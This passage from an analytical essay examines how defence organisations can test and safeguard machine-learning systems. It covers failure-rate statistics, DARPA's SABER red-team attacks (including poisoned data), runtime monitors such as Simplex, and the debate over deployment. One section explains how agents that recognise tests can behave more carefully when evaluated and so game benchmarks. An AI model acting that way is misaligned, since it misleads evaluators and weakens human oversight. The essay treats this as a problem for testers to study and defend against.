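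The smaller design cannot fully separate the effects of different pairs of conditions. If snow and low sun are harmful only together, testers may need more trials to identify that pair. Factorial designs are better at finding which conditions matter than at proving that failures are rare. For the Air Force's missile detector, testing all eight combinations of sensor, angle and number of missiles could have shown which change caused the failure.

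Testers usually know something about a system before they start, and Littlewood and Strigini show how to include that knowledge. After a failure-free test lasting t₀ hours, the probability of a further t hours without failure is

( (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t) )ᵃ,

where a and b describe the observer's beliefs before the test. An observer with no prior beliefs has a = 1 and b = 0, so the probability is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, this observer gives even odds that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures.

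After the same test, an observer with a = 1 would need b = 999,000 to give even odds that the system will run for another million hours without failure. Before the test began, that observer would already have given even odds on 999,000 hours, so nearly all of their confidence comes from the prior belief rather than the test.

Prior knowledge helps more when the required reliability is lower. If experience with a nearly identical detector counts as 20,000 trials, only 10,000 more are needed to reach the required 30,000. Justifying the 20,000 is difficult, because Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two programs are. A developer's good record provides only modest support. In Littlewood and Strigini's simplest model, a developer who has succeeded in all five past projects has a 6/7 (86%) chance of succeeding in the next.

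Even so, ignoring prior knowledge is unrealistic. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, criticises the RAND calculation for this, since nobody would develop a vehicle without taking precautions that support some confidence in it. The post argues for calculating how much the driving adds to that confidence. A mathematical certificate could provide part of the prior evidence for a detector, but only for the small changes it covers.

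### Lincoln Laboratory's advice

In a report for the US Defense Department, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) wrote that the defence community had often failed to follow the machine-learning field's own best practices for evaluation. It made four recommendations:

- Use test sets that are large and varied enough to represent future conditions.
- Keep test data separate from the data used to design and train the model.
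- Measure how performance changes when inputs are slightly altered or corrupted.
- Test on data from different distributions, such as a new sensor or threat.

A test set loses its value once developers can learn from it, even if they never train on it. Suppose a contractor submits 20 versions of a detector, all with a true accuracy of 90%, and the army tests them on the same 1,000 images. Chance alone will make the best score about 91.8%. Reporting that score would overstate the detector's accuracy by nearly two points. Lincoln Laboratory prefers that evaluators use a new test set at each milestone, or run the model themselves without releasing the images. It also proposes asking developers to predict their score, since a large gap between the prediction and the result suggests that the model has fitted its training data too closely.

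The laboratory recommends testing altered inputs with robustness curves, which plot performance against the size of the change. It recommends one curve for random changes and another for the worst changes that an attack can find. The second curve is recommended even when an opponent is unlikely to manipulate inputs, because the attack may reveal other vulnerabilities. Where possible, testers should also change the real scene. For a vehicle detector, they could put a net over a truck as well as alter pixels in its photograph.

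The laboratory prefers models that tolerate larger changes before falling below the required performance, even if they make somewhat more errors on unaltered inputs. This preference is sensible only if the tested changes resemble those expected in use, since a network that resists small pixel changes can still do badly in fog.

Operators also need to know what the tests covered, and Lincoln Laboratory asks evaluators to tell them the conditions and assumptions. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) similarly argues that, for software in general, a claim of dependability must be explicit, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions.

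### SABER's field exercises

DARPA's SABER programme is meant to find weaknesses in the military's AI systems by attacking them. Its red team, which plays the enemy, will attack ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years. Bastian (2025), the programme manager, presented this plan to potential bidders in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*.

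In the first exercise, an autonomous ground vehicle has to cross increasingly difficult terrain while the red team tries to reduce its average speed. The second uses a rotary-wing drone designed to complete reconnaissance or strike missions without direct human control, and the red team tries to make those missions fail. The red team can combine physical objects, manipulated data, computer intrusion and electronic warfare, as long as they affect the AI components.

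Each exercise lasts nine months, with experiments of at least seven days each at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The whole programme takes 24 months. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, which would put the end in autumn 2027.

The red team will work with white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, which presumably means having almost no information about the target. Varying the access is one of the best features of the plan, because comparing the four levels could show how much an attacker's access matters. The team will also test poisoned data, although DARPA does not guarantee that the system's developers will train on it.

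SABER measures the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack on a normalised scale, and the weights θ add up to 1. If an attack slows the vehicle from 20 to 10 kilometres per hour, P is 0.5. If T and C are also 0.5 and the weights are equal, R is 2. Halving the time needed to prepare the attack raises R to 2.4, although the attack slows the vehicle no further. That 20% increase would meet the target for the third experiment. Because R alone doesn't show how badly the vehicle performed, a buyer should ask for the three components separately.

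SABER's ground vehicle and drone differ on all five characteristics that Bastian compares: viewpoint, lighting, sensors, movement and the directions from which an attack can arrive. This gives the red team varied experience, but if an attack works on one system and fails on the other, the comparison won't show which difference was responsible.

The exercises also cannot establish a low failure rate. Eight seven-day experiments with 20 runs a day would provide 1,120 runs, too few to support a claim of a failure rate much below 1 in 370. The exercises are useful for finding weaknesses that random trials would miss. The public may learn little about those weaknesses, because participants need a Secret clearance and researchers need DARPA's approval to publish.

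### AI Forge and the problem with benchmarks

SABER excludes language models, but they are covered by AI Forge, which DARPA runs with the US National Science Foundation and a NIST centre for AI standards. AI Forge gives university teams access to leading models and large amounts of computing power to work on problems with little immediate commercial value. Representatives of eight AI companies and more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies agreed on the list of problems at a workshop in January 2026.

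In the programme's guide, DARPA writes that current benchmark results for AI agents "do not credibly predict real-world performance". (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running programs.) According to DARPA, these benchmarks leave out the complexity of real operations, and capable agents can game them once they recognise that they are being tested. DARPA calls for tests that deliberately disrupt the agent's surroundings and for ways to estimate the risk of rare but catastrophic failures.

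DARPA also wants benchmarks for adversarial robustness, with common metrics, realistic threat models and repeatable tests credible enough to support certification. Repeatable tests are hard to design when attackers adapt, because a fixed set of attacks would soon become outdated. A standard could instead fix the attackers' access, time and budget, and let them choose their attacks. Results would then vary with the attackers' skill, so a certifier might need several independent teams.

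### Why language models are harder to test

A vehicle detector has one task, and each image usually has a clear right answer. But users can ask a general-purpose language model to summarise an intelligence report, write code or plan a supply route. Nobody has a full list of possible requests to sample at random, so it is unclear which population of requests a test result describes. A claim about one task, such as summarising maintenance reports in English, is much easier to test than a claim about the whole model.

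Grading is another source of error. Suppose testers use an automatic grader that misses half of all failures. After 30,000 trials with no reported failure, they can claim only that the true rate is below 1 in 5,000. If the grader also flags 1% of good answers as failures, people will have to check about 300 false alarms.

Long tasks require even greater reliability at each step. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake at each of 50 steps, about 1 task in 200 will contain one. To keep the rate per task to 1 in 10,000, the rate per step must be about 1 in 500,000. This calculation treats the steps as independent, but an early mistake can make later ones more likely. DARPA's guide notes that some of the most consequential failures develop over many interactions and are hard to trace to their cause.

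Vendors can release new versions faster than testers can examine them. If a vendor replaces its model every two months, a nine-month exercise like SABER's would span four or five versions. The customer can keep using the tested version, but then misses improvements and may depend on the vendor to keep supporting it.

A model that recognises tests undermines the statistics in a way that additional trials may not fix. Let r be the share of test tasks that an agent recognises as tests, and suppose that it never fails on those. If q is its failure rate on all other tasks, the test will show a failure rate of only

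(1 − r) · q.

With r = 0.9, 30,000 clean trials show only that q is below 1 in 1,000, instead of 1 in 10,000. With r = 1, the trials give no information about q. Testers rarely know r, and asking the model may not reveal it. An agent could behave more carefully in tests without planning to deceive anyone. Training on many test-like tasks could teach it to be careful when it sees an artificial company name or an unusually tidy set of files, and it may be less careful when those cues are absent.

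*NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for developers to train on them, but a model may still recognise an unfamiliar question as part of a test. A better approach is to build trials from recorded real tasks, keep the original file names and clutter, and compare the agent's behaviour in those trials with its logged behaviour in real use. A large difference would be strong evidence that the test is unrepresentative, whether or not the agent recognised it as a test.

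## Can a dependable system be built around an unreliable model?

When testing can't show that a model fails rarely enough, engineers can design the rest of the system so that the model's failures do less harm. They have long done this with other unreliable parts. A twin-engined airliner can land on one engine, so its designers don't have to prove that engines never fail.

A safeguard's benefit depends on how often it catches the errors the model actually makes. If a model errs on 2% of cases and a reviewer catches 90% of those errors, errors remain in 0.2% of cases (2% × 0.1). If the errors look plausible and the reviewer catches only 40% of them, errors remain in 1.2% of cases (2% × 0.6). In 10,000 cases, that is 120 errors instead of 20.

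Reviewers also overrule correct answers. If they wrongly change 1% of the 9,800 correct ones, they add 98 errors. The careful reviewer's total rises to 118, still below the model's original 200. The other reviewer's total rises to 218, so the system would make fewer errors without a reviewer.

### Limits on use and unfamiliar inputs

The simplest safeguard is to use a model only in conditions where evidence supports it. Developers of self-driving cars call these conditions the operational design domain. For a vehicle detector, the domain might be daylight, one named camera and a height of 500 to 2,000 metres. Software can enforce those limits with a clock, the camera's serial number and an altimeter, none of which depends on the model. But no instrument can measure whether the vehicles themselves have changed, for example whether tanks have lost their turrets. An enemy who learns the limits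 can also move at night, when the detector is off.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can help with conditions that no instrument measures. A network's later layers turn each image into a list of numbers, called features, from which the last layer chooses a label. A simple method records the average μ and standard deviation σ of every feature for each class in the training data. For a new image with features h, it calculates

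D² = Σ (hᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ²

for the nearest class and flags the image if D² is above a threshold. Unlike ordinary confidence, D² measures how far the image is from the training examples.

Such a detector can produce many false alarms. Suppose it flags 80% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones, and 1% of images are unfamiliar. Out of 10,000 images, it flags 80 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. About six in seven flags are false, so operators may learn to ignore them.

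The features also come from the model's training, so the detector can share the model's blind spots. If the network never learned to respond to turrets, a tank without one may have normal features. Using a separate model doesn't always solve this. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) tested models trained to estimate how probable a picture is. After training on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, a model rated photographs of house numbers as more probable than CIFAR-10 pictures.

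Attackers can target the detector as well. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods with attacks designed to fool the detector and the classifier together.

### Abstention and conformal prediction

A system can abstain and pass a case to a person when it flags the input or has low confidence in its answer. Suppose a model makes 500 errors on 10,000 images, 300 of them among the 1,000 images on which it is least confident. If it abstains on those 1,000, it makes 200 errors on the other 9,000, and its error rate falls from 5% to 2.2%, but someone has to examine the 1,000 images. Abstention does almost nothing for a model that is confidently wrong, as the Air Force's missile detector was. It also lets an opponent overwhelm the reviewers with doubtful inputs.

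Conformal prediction offers a guarantee that doesn't require the model's confidence to be calibrated. It replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers. Take a model that distinguishes ten types of vehicle. An engineer collects 999 labelled images that the model did not train on and gives each a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the true label. The engineer then sorts the scores and takes the 900th smallest as the threshold q. For a new image x, the set C(x) contains every label in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − q. The guarantee is

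Pr[ y is in C(x) ] ≥ 90%,

where y is the true label. The proof is short. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 900 in 1,000 chance of being among the lowest 900, and then the set includes the true label.

The guarantee holds even for a bad model, which produces larger sets. A set containing all ten types always includes the right one but doesn't help the operator identify it.

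The first step of the proof fails under distribution shift. If snow makes the model less confident in the true labels, the scores of snow images will tend to fall near the top of the ranking, and more than 10% of them will exceed the threshold. The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose the 999 images are 95% desert and 5% snow, and the sets contain the right answer for 92% of desert images and 52% of snow images. The average is the guaranteed 90%, but it falls to 72% in a deployment with equal amounts of both.

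An engineer with enough labelled snow images can restore the guarantee in snow by setting a separate threshold for it. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proposed adjusting the threshold continually, so that the prediction sets grow after a miss and shrink slightly after a success. This keeps the long-run share of misses near the target under any shift, even one that an opponent chooses. However, the method needs the right answer after each prediction, which is realistic when forecasting tomorrow's network traffic but not when the system misses a tank that nobody else noticed.

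### A second sensor or a second model

Different detectors' errors usually have common causes, so adding a second detector helps less than it would if the errors were independent. If two detectors each missed 2% of vehicles independently, 0.04% of vehicles would get past both. But suppose 4% of vehicles are under nets, and each detector misses half of those and no others, which is still 2% of all vehicles. Even if chance alone decides which netted vehicles each one misses, 4% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1% of vehicles get past both, 25 times as many as with independent errors. If both detectors miss exactly the same vehicles, 2% get past both, the same as with one detector.

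Separate development teams don't guarantee independent errors. Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program for deciding whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, then ran every version on a million test cases. The individual programs were very reliable, but more than a thousand cases made at least two of them fail, far more than independence would predict. Different programmers made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

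Language models have a similar problem, which matters because developers often use one model to check another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more closely correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. Using a second leading model as a checker may therefore give less protection than its accuracy suggests.

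Adding a different kind of sensor is usually better than adding another model that uses the same camera. Radar works in the dark and through cloud, and a heat sensor may reveal an engine under a net. But an opponent can buy nets that block several kinds of sensor. The designer also has to decide what happens when the sensors disagree. Raising an alarm when either sensor detects a vehicle reduces misses but keeps most of the false alarms from both, while requiring both to agree reduces false alarms but increases misses.

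### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture applies to a model that controls a machine. Lui Sha, who helped develop it at Carnegie Mellon University, described it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a runtime monitor that switches to the simple controller when the machine nears a limit. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the well-understood control laws of the older 747.

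The monitor has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. Imagine a drone that must stay above a certain height. It is descending at 50 metres per second, the handover takes half a second, and the simple controller can then accelerate it upwards at 20 metres per second squared. The drone falls 25 metres during the handover and another

50² / (2 × 20) = 62.5 metres

before it levels out, or 87.5 metres in total. That isn't enough of a margin, because the AI might steepen the dive during the half second. If it can accelerate the drone downwards at the same rate, the speed reaches 60 metres per second and the total rises to 117.5 metres. A monitor that always switches at or before that margin will keep the drone above the limit, whatever the AI commands.

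This guarantee is strong because it holds even for an untested AI and after any update to the AI. But it assumes that the altimeter is correct and that the drone responds as expected, which it may not after battle damage. An opponent who can interfere with the altimeter can also trigger the handover on purpose. The guarantee also requires a limit that instruments can measure and a simple action that is safe, and neither exists for deciding whether a vehicle is a tank or a bus.

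### The X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that can pass control to experimental software. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme used it to test AI agents that had learned to dogfight in simulation. The agents first flew the aircraft in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew it against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

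The safeguards resembled Simplex, with safety pilots added. If the agents exceeded set limits, the aircraft's software disconnected them and the ordinary flight controls took over. The safety pilots on board could also disconnect the agents with a switch. The test team started with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to nose-to-nose attacks.

DARPA announced in April 2024 that the safety pilots had never needed the switch during the dogfights. It also said the teams had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. Those changes are probably the best evidence for this approach, because nobody could have verified a new dogfighting agent from scratch between flights. Independent limits and a pilot ready to take over allowed the teams to fly agents they were still changing.

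The flights provide much less evidence about the agents' own reliability. By the rule used earlier for failure-free trials, 21 flights without a failure would support a failure rate below about 1 in 7, and the software changed over the course of the flights. DARPA did not say who won the dogfights, and it did not report training an opponent specifically to exploit the agents, as researchers did with the Go programs.

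Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 and said afterwards that he would trust its AI to decide whether to launch weapons. The flights offer little support for that, because the limits concerned how the aircraft flew, and a monitor that prevents collisions can't distinguish an enemy fighter from an airliner.

### The Chinese ship

In many military uses, a person is the only safeguard between a model's answer and an action. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

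According to CNN's sources, a special operations analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard report. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that four people said the military moved towards intercepting the ship, and two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and stopped the operation.

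Many outlets ran the story within days, but they all relied on the same four unnamed people, so the number of articles adds nothing to the evidence. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Pentagon did not answer CNN. A defence official later told The Daily Beast, in *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". Three senators have asked inspectors general to investigate, though Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish the failures.

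If the account is right, the analyst was the first human check and missed the error. The second use of AI then made later checks harder, because it made the claim look like ordinary intelligence. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that the report was formatted like any other and that commanders treated it as accurate. The error was caught by checking the underlying information. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says that more experienced analysts did this, a detail missing from other accounts.

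People can make the same mistake without a chatbot. In 1993 the US government insisted that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but inspectors who searched it in Saudi Arabia found none. One near miss therefore can't show that AI makes false reports more common. One of CNN's sources said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but nobody has published a count of them, or a comparable count for reports that analysts wrote without AI.

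### How often people catch bad advice

Controlled experiments give a better idea of how much protection a human reviewer provides. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulator. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had help from a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without one. When it recommended a wrong action, they followed its advice about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

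Expertise helps, but only to a limited extent. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
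| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

If reviewers caught errors at these rates, the model with 2% errors would still leave between 1.1% and 1.6% of cases wrong. Assuming that a reviewer catches 40% of plausible errors is therefore not especially pessimistic. Radiologists are not intelligence analysts, and some of the scans may have been hard to classify even without any advice. Still, the pattern is consistent with Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, which relays a claim by CNN's sources that younger analysts are more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny.

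Chatbots may make the problem worse, because they explain their answers fluently and tend to agree with the user. Defense One (2026) describes research from the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results, and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. It also describes a Princeton paper, which found that a chatbot's flattery gave users false confidence. An analyst who already suspects a ship could become more certain without any new evidence.

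Telling people to be careful is unlikely to be enough. It is better for analysts to record their own judgement before seeing the model's answer, so that any disagreement is visible. This takes time, and several intelligence officials told CNN that AI was already increasing the pressure on analysts to produce reports faster.

### Fast plans in the DASH experiments

The algorithm mentioned earlier that planned attacks in 10 seconds, sometimes with infrared-guided weapons under cloud, took part in the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. In these experiments, software teams and military staff work on the same simulated battle problems, such as which aircraft and weapons to send against a target, and the Air Force compares their plans.

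Generating plans quickly saves little time if people have to check every plan. If the software produces ten plans in 10 seconds and an officer needs two minutes to check each, the process takes about 20 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes a person took to write one plan. The officer could save time by checking only the plan that the software ranks first, but that depends on the ranking being good.

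The software's later results were much better. The Air Force reported that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid. Human staff took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans met the same standard. These figures weaken the objection that machine plans are generally unworkable, and they show that human plans can be poor too. But the 97% is for the best system only, and selecting a system after seeing the results tends to overstate its performance. The remaining 3% could also be harder for staff to spot than the early mistakes, because a plan based on an outdated position for a friendly unit can look sound, whereas any officer knows that cloud interferes with an infrared seeker.

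In planning, unlike in image recognition, ordinary software can check many of the rules. A program can compare a weapon's requirements with the weather forecast, or an aircraft's fuel with the distance it has to fly. On a cloudy day, such a check would reject every infrared weapon that needs clear sky, however many plans it had to review. It couldn't detect a wrong forecast or position, because the plan and the check would use the same false data.

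### Weaknesses that safeguards share with the model

A safeguard can compensate for a model's weakness by using information that the model lacks or handles badly. Altimeters and maps can stop an AI from flying too low or leaving the tested area, and a rule can reject a weapon that doesn't suit the weather. A second sensor can compensate for many failures caused by darkness or a faulty camera. None of these safeguards requires the model to detect its own errors.

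Safeguards are much weaker against errors that start in the evidence. A wooden tank that fools the detector will probably also fool an analyst who has only the same photograph. Similarly, an officer who reads only the finished report on a ship's cargo can't find a mistake in how the chatbot read the manifest. Adding more readers of the report would help little, since they would all lack the manifest too.

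Opponents make shared weaknesses more important, because they can look for inputs that get past both the model and its safeguards. The average catch rate is then a poor guide to performance under attack, just as average accuracy is for the model. Buyers can at least test reviewers on mistakes the model has really made, including some caused by attackers who know the safeguards. In an exercise, they can mix these mistakes unannounced into the reviewers' normal work. If the reviewers catch 90 of 100, the true catch rate for such errors is probably between 83% and 94%. If they catch 40, the buyer has learned, before anyone acts on the model's output in a real operation, that the human check removes less than half of the risk.

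## Should wide deployment for defence wait for proven robustness?

Armed forces and network defenders have to decide whether to use machine learning before anyone can show that it fails rarely enough. Supporters of waiting can ask for a tested limit on the failure rate in the conditions of use, and for a serious attempt by capable attackers to break the system. These are more attainable than a mathematical proof. An army that required one would wait for ever for a vehicle detector, because nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a tank.

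### The case for waiting

The argument has five premises:

1. A wrong output from a defence system can kill people or set off a confrontation between states.
2. Opponents will search for inputs that cause such outputs.
3. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so an input that defeats one copy will probably defeat the rest.
4. Present tests and proofs don't limit how often this will happen or how much harm it will do.
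5. Nobody should deploy a system widely while its worst failures have no known limit.

It follows that wide deployment should wait until somebody has established such a limit.

Shared weaknesses matter more than an average error rate suggests. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have a 1% chance of misjudging a certain situation. If their errors are independent, about 10 will be wrong, and the chance of more than 30 errors is below one in a million. Suppose instead that the soldiers are replaced by 1,000 copies of a model that has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that makes it misjudge that situation. The expected number of errors is still 10, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 copies will be wrong at once. An opponent who finds the flaw can also choose when the errors happen.

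The antivirus bypass and the attacks on Go programs are good evidence that opponents can find such flaws. The last premise is the most disputable, and it concerns values rather than technology. Armies already deploy tired soldiers in unfamiliar towns, although nobody has put a firm limit on the errors those soldiers might make. A supporter of waiting can reply that soldiers seldom all make the same mistake at once, and that armies know from long experience roughly how bad their mistakes get.

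The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government until 2021, used the phrase "justified confidence" to mean trust based on evidence of how a system performs. Its final report warned that leaders and operators would reject systems that failed unpredictably. But the commission urged the Pentagon to adopt AI quickly and opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, so it saw testing as a way to speed up adoption.

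AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing targets. But he says people must first be confident that "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

### Anthropic and fully autonomous weapons

The best-known recent argument for waiting came from Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier whose model Claude was already in use for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The company's chief executive set out two limits in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). One was on mass surveillance of Americans. The other was on weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved, because "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully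 autonomous weapons".

Amodei's claim is narrow, because he called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and accepted that fully autonomous ones might also prove critical one day. He said that fully autonomous weapons needed guardrails that did not yet exist, and that the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research on reliability. He gave no failure rate and did not say how reliable the weapons would have to be for Anthropic to agree to their use, so it is unclear what evidence would end the wait.

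The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude "for all lawful purposes", but it didn't claim that the model was ready for weapons that operate without human involvement. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no wish to develop such weapons, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. In Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026), the under secretary Emil Michael accuses Amodei of wanting to control the US military himself. The dispute was therefore mainly about whether a supplier or the government decides when a model is reliable enough.

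President Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. On 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). If seven others are available, a supplier that refuses can keep its own model out of a weapon but can't make an army wait.

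### The case against waiting

People who favour faster deployment argue that waiting also does harm, because it leaves soldiers and civilians exposed to the failings of present methods. In their view, a new system only has to do better than those methods. They add that using a system reveals failures that no test would, and that rivals will deploy their own in the meantime. They conclude that an army should deploy a system once it expects more good than harm from it, and improve it in use.

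The January 2026 AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, argues against waiting. Hegseth wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means AI behaviour that doesn't fully match what people intend. He gave no estimate of either risk, and he could well be right about office software but wrong about missiles.

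Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, argued in 2021 that a model that identified targets better than soldiers do could prevent many civilian casualties. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* reports that he cited an analysis in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces had caused in the Afghan cases examined.

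The size of the benefit depends on how the army uses the model. Imagine 1,000 strikes that kill 100 civilians, 50 of them through misidentification. If a model halves the deaths from misidentification, the total falls to 75. But if faster targeting also doubles the number of strikes, the total rises to 150, unless the extra strikes shorten the war. Work's argument also depends on the model being better than soldiers in the same conditions. According to public figures from early 2024, soldiers were better than software at recognising tanks, though current software may have overtaken them.

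The argument from field data is convincing where users notice mistakes, as they did with Maven in the Ukrainian snow. In the strategy, Hegseth asked for feedback "within days not years" and for updates faster than the enemy can adapt. But operators can't report errors they don't notice, and if the system is a weapon, its errors may kill other people before developers can learn from them.

Rivals are not waiting for proven robustness. Russia deployed the V2U drone in February 2025, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The article relies on Ukrainian intelligence for its claim that the drone can find, select and attack targets without an operator. If such drones work well, delay becomes riskier, but Russia's deployment doesn't show that they do. And if an army's own model has a hidden flaw, wide deployment gives a rival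 more to gain from finding it.

### Matching the proof to the stakes

A middle position asks for more evidence when a failure would do more harm, and less when people can undo the harm. A simple calculation makes this more exact. Let N be the number of uses a year, h the harm from one failure, r the share of that harm that people can prevent or undo in time, and H the total harm that the organisation will accept in a year. The highest acceptable failure rate is then

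p = H / ( N · h · (1 − r) ).

Showing that the true failure rate is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure. The invented figures in this table illustrate how quickly the required number of trials can grow.

| System | Uses a year | Harm per failure | Share undone | Accepted harm a year | Highest failure rate | Failure-free trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document search tool | 100,000 | 1 hour of work | 90% | 1,000 hours | 1 in 10 | 30 |
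| Malware detector, false alarms only | 1,000,000 | 1 hour of work | 90% | 100 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Target-recognition weapon | 1,000 | 5 deaths | 0% | 0.5 deaths | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

The formula also supports expanding deployment in stages. If the army uses the weapon only 10 times in a year, the same accepted harm allows a failure rate of 1 in 100, which takes about 300 trials to show. The army can then gather more evidence before the next expansion. The calculation covers only average failures, so a system that faces opponents also needs testing by adaptive attackers. Someone must also state H, and few officials would want to do so publicly when it is measured in deaths.

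For a document search tool, the case for waiting is weak as long as people use it to find files and then read the originals. Human searchers miss files too, and a bad search does little harm. The risk is greater when a user passes on the tool's summary as fact, as apparently happened in the false report about a Chinese ship's cargo. An opponent could also plant a document for the tool to find. It makes sense to release such a tool widely but require users to check the source documents before anyone uses its output to support a strike or a boarding.

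A malware detector faces constant attack, and one bypass may work on every machine that runs it. The case for waiting is still weak, because criminals keep changing their programs and no team of people could inspect a million files. If resisting attack conflicts with keeping up to date, as Hoffman argued, then requiring full proof before every update would leave the network with an old detector. A better approach is to deploy the detector widely, release updates in stages and run a different kind of defence beside it. The most sensitive networks need more evidence, because operators can restore a wrongly blocked file but can't recover secrets an intruder has copied.

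The case for waiting is strongest for a target-recognition weapon, because nobody can reverse a mistaken strike and an enemy has a strong reason to build decoys. A supporter of deployment could answer this by showing that the weapon makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do on the same scenes, including ones with snow, nets and civilian vehicles. Even then, the standard of proof should depend on the mission. A weapon that searches for vehicles in a town needs far more evidence than one that shoots down missiles over open sea, even if both use the same model. The missile defence weapon endangers few civilians, and a delay could lead to the loss of the ship.

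Parts of the Pentagon already vary their requirements according to risk. Software rules that took effect in September 2026 require human review and approval of AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. In a memo on counter-drone equipment signed the same month, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. The memo allows interim or time-limited approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

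The counter-drone memo also requires officials to use another service's test results when commanders face the same threat. This saves time with a radio jammer, but with a machine-learning model it could mean relying on desert test results in snow, where the same enemy drone can look quite different.

### What the rules require

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, has required since 2012 that such weapons work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The current version, from January 2023, adds that the adversaries should take "realistic and practicable countermeasures", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Testing only against a fixed list of old attacks would hardly meet this requirement.

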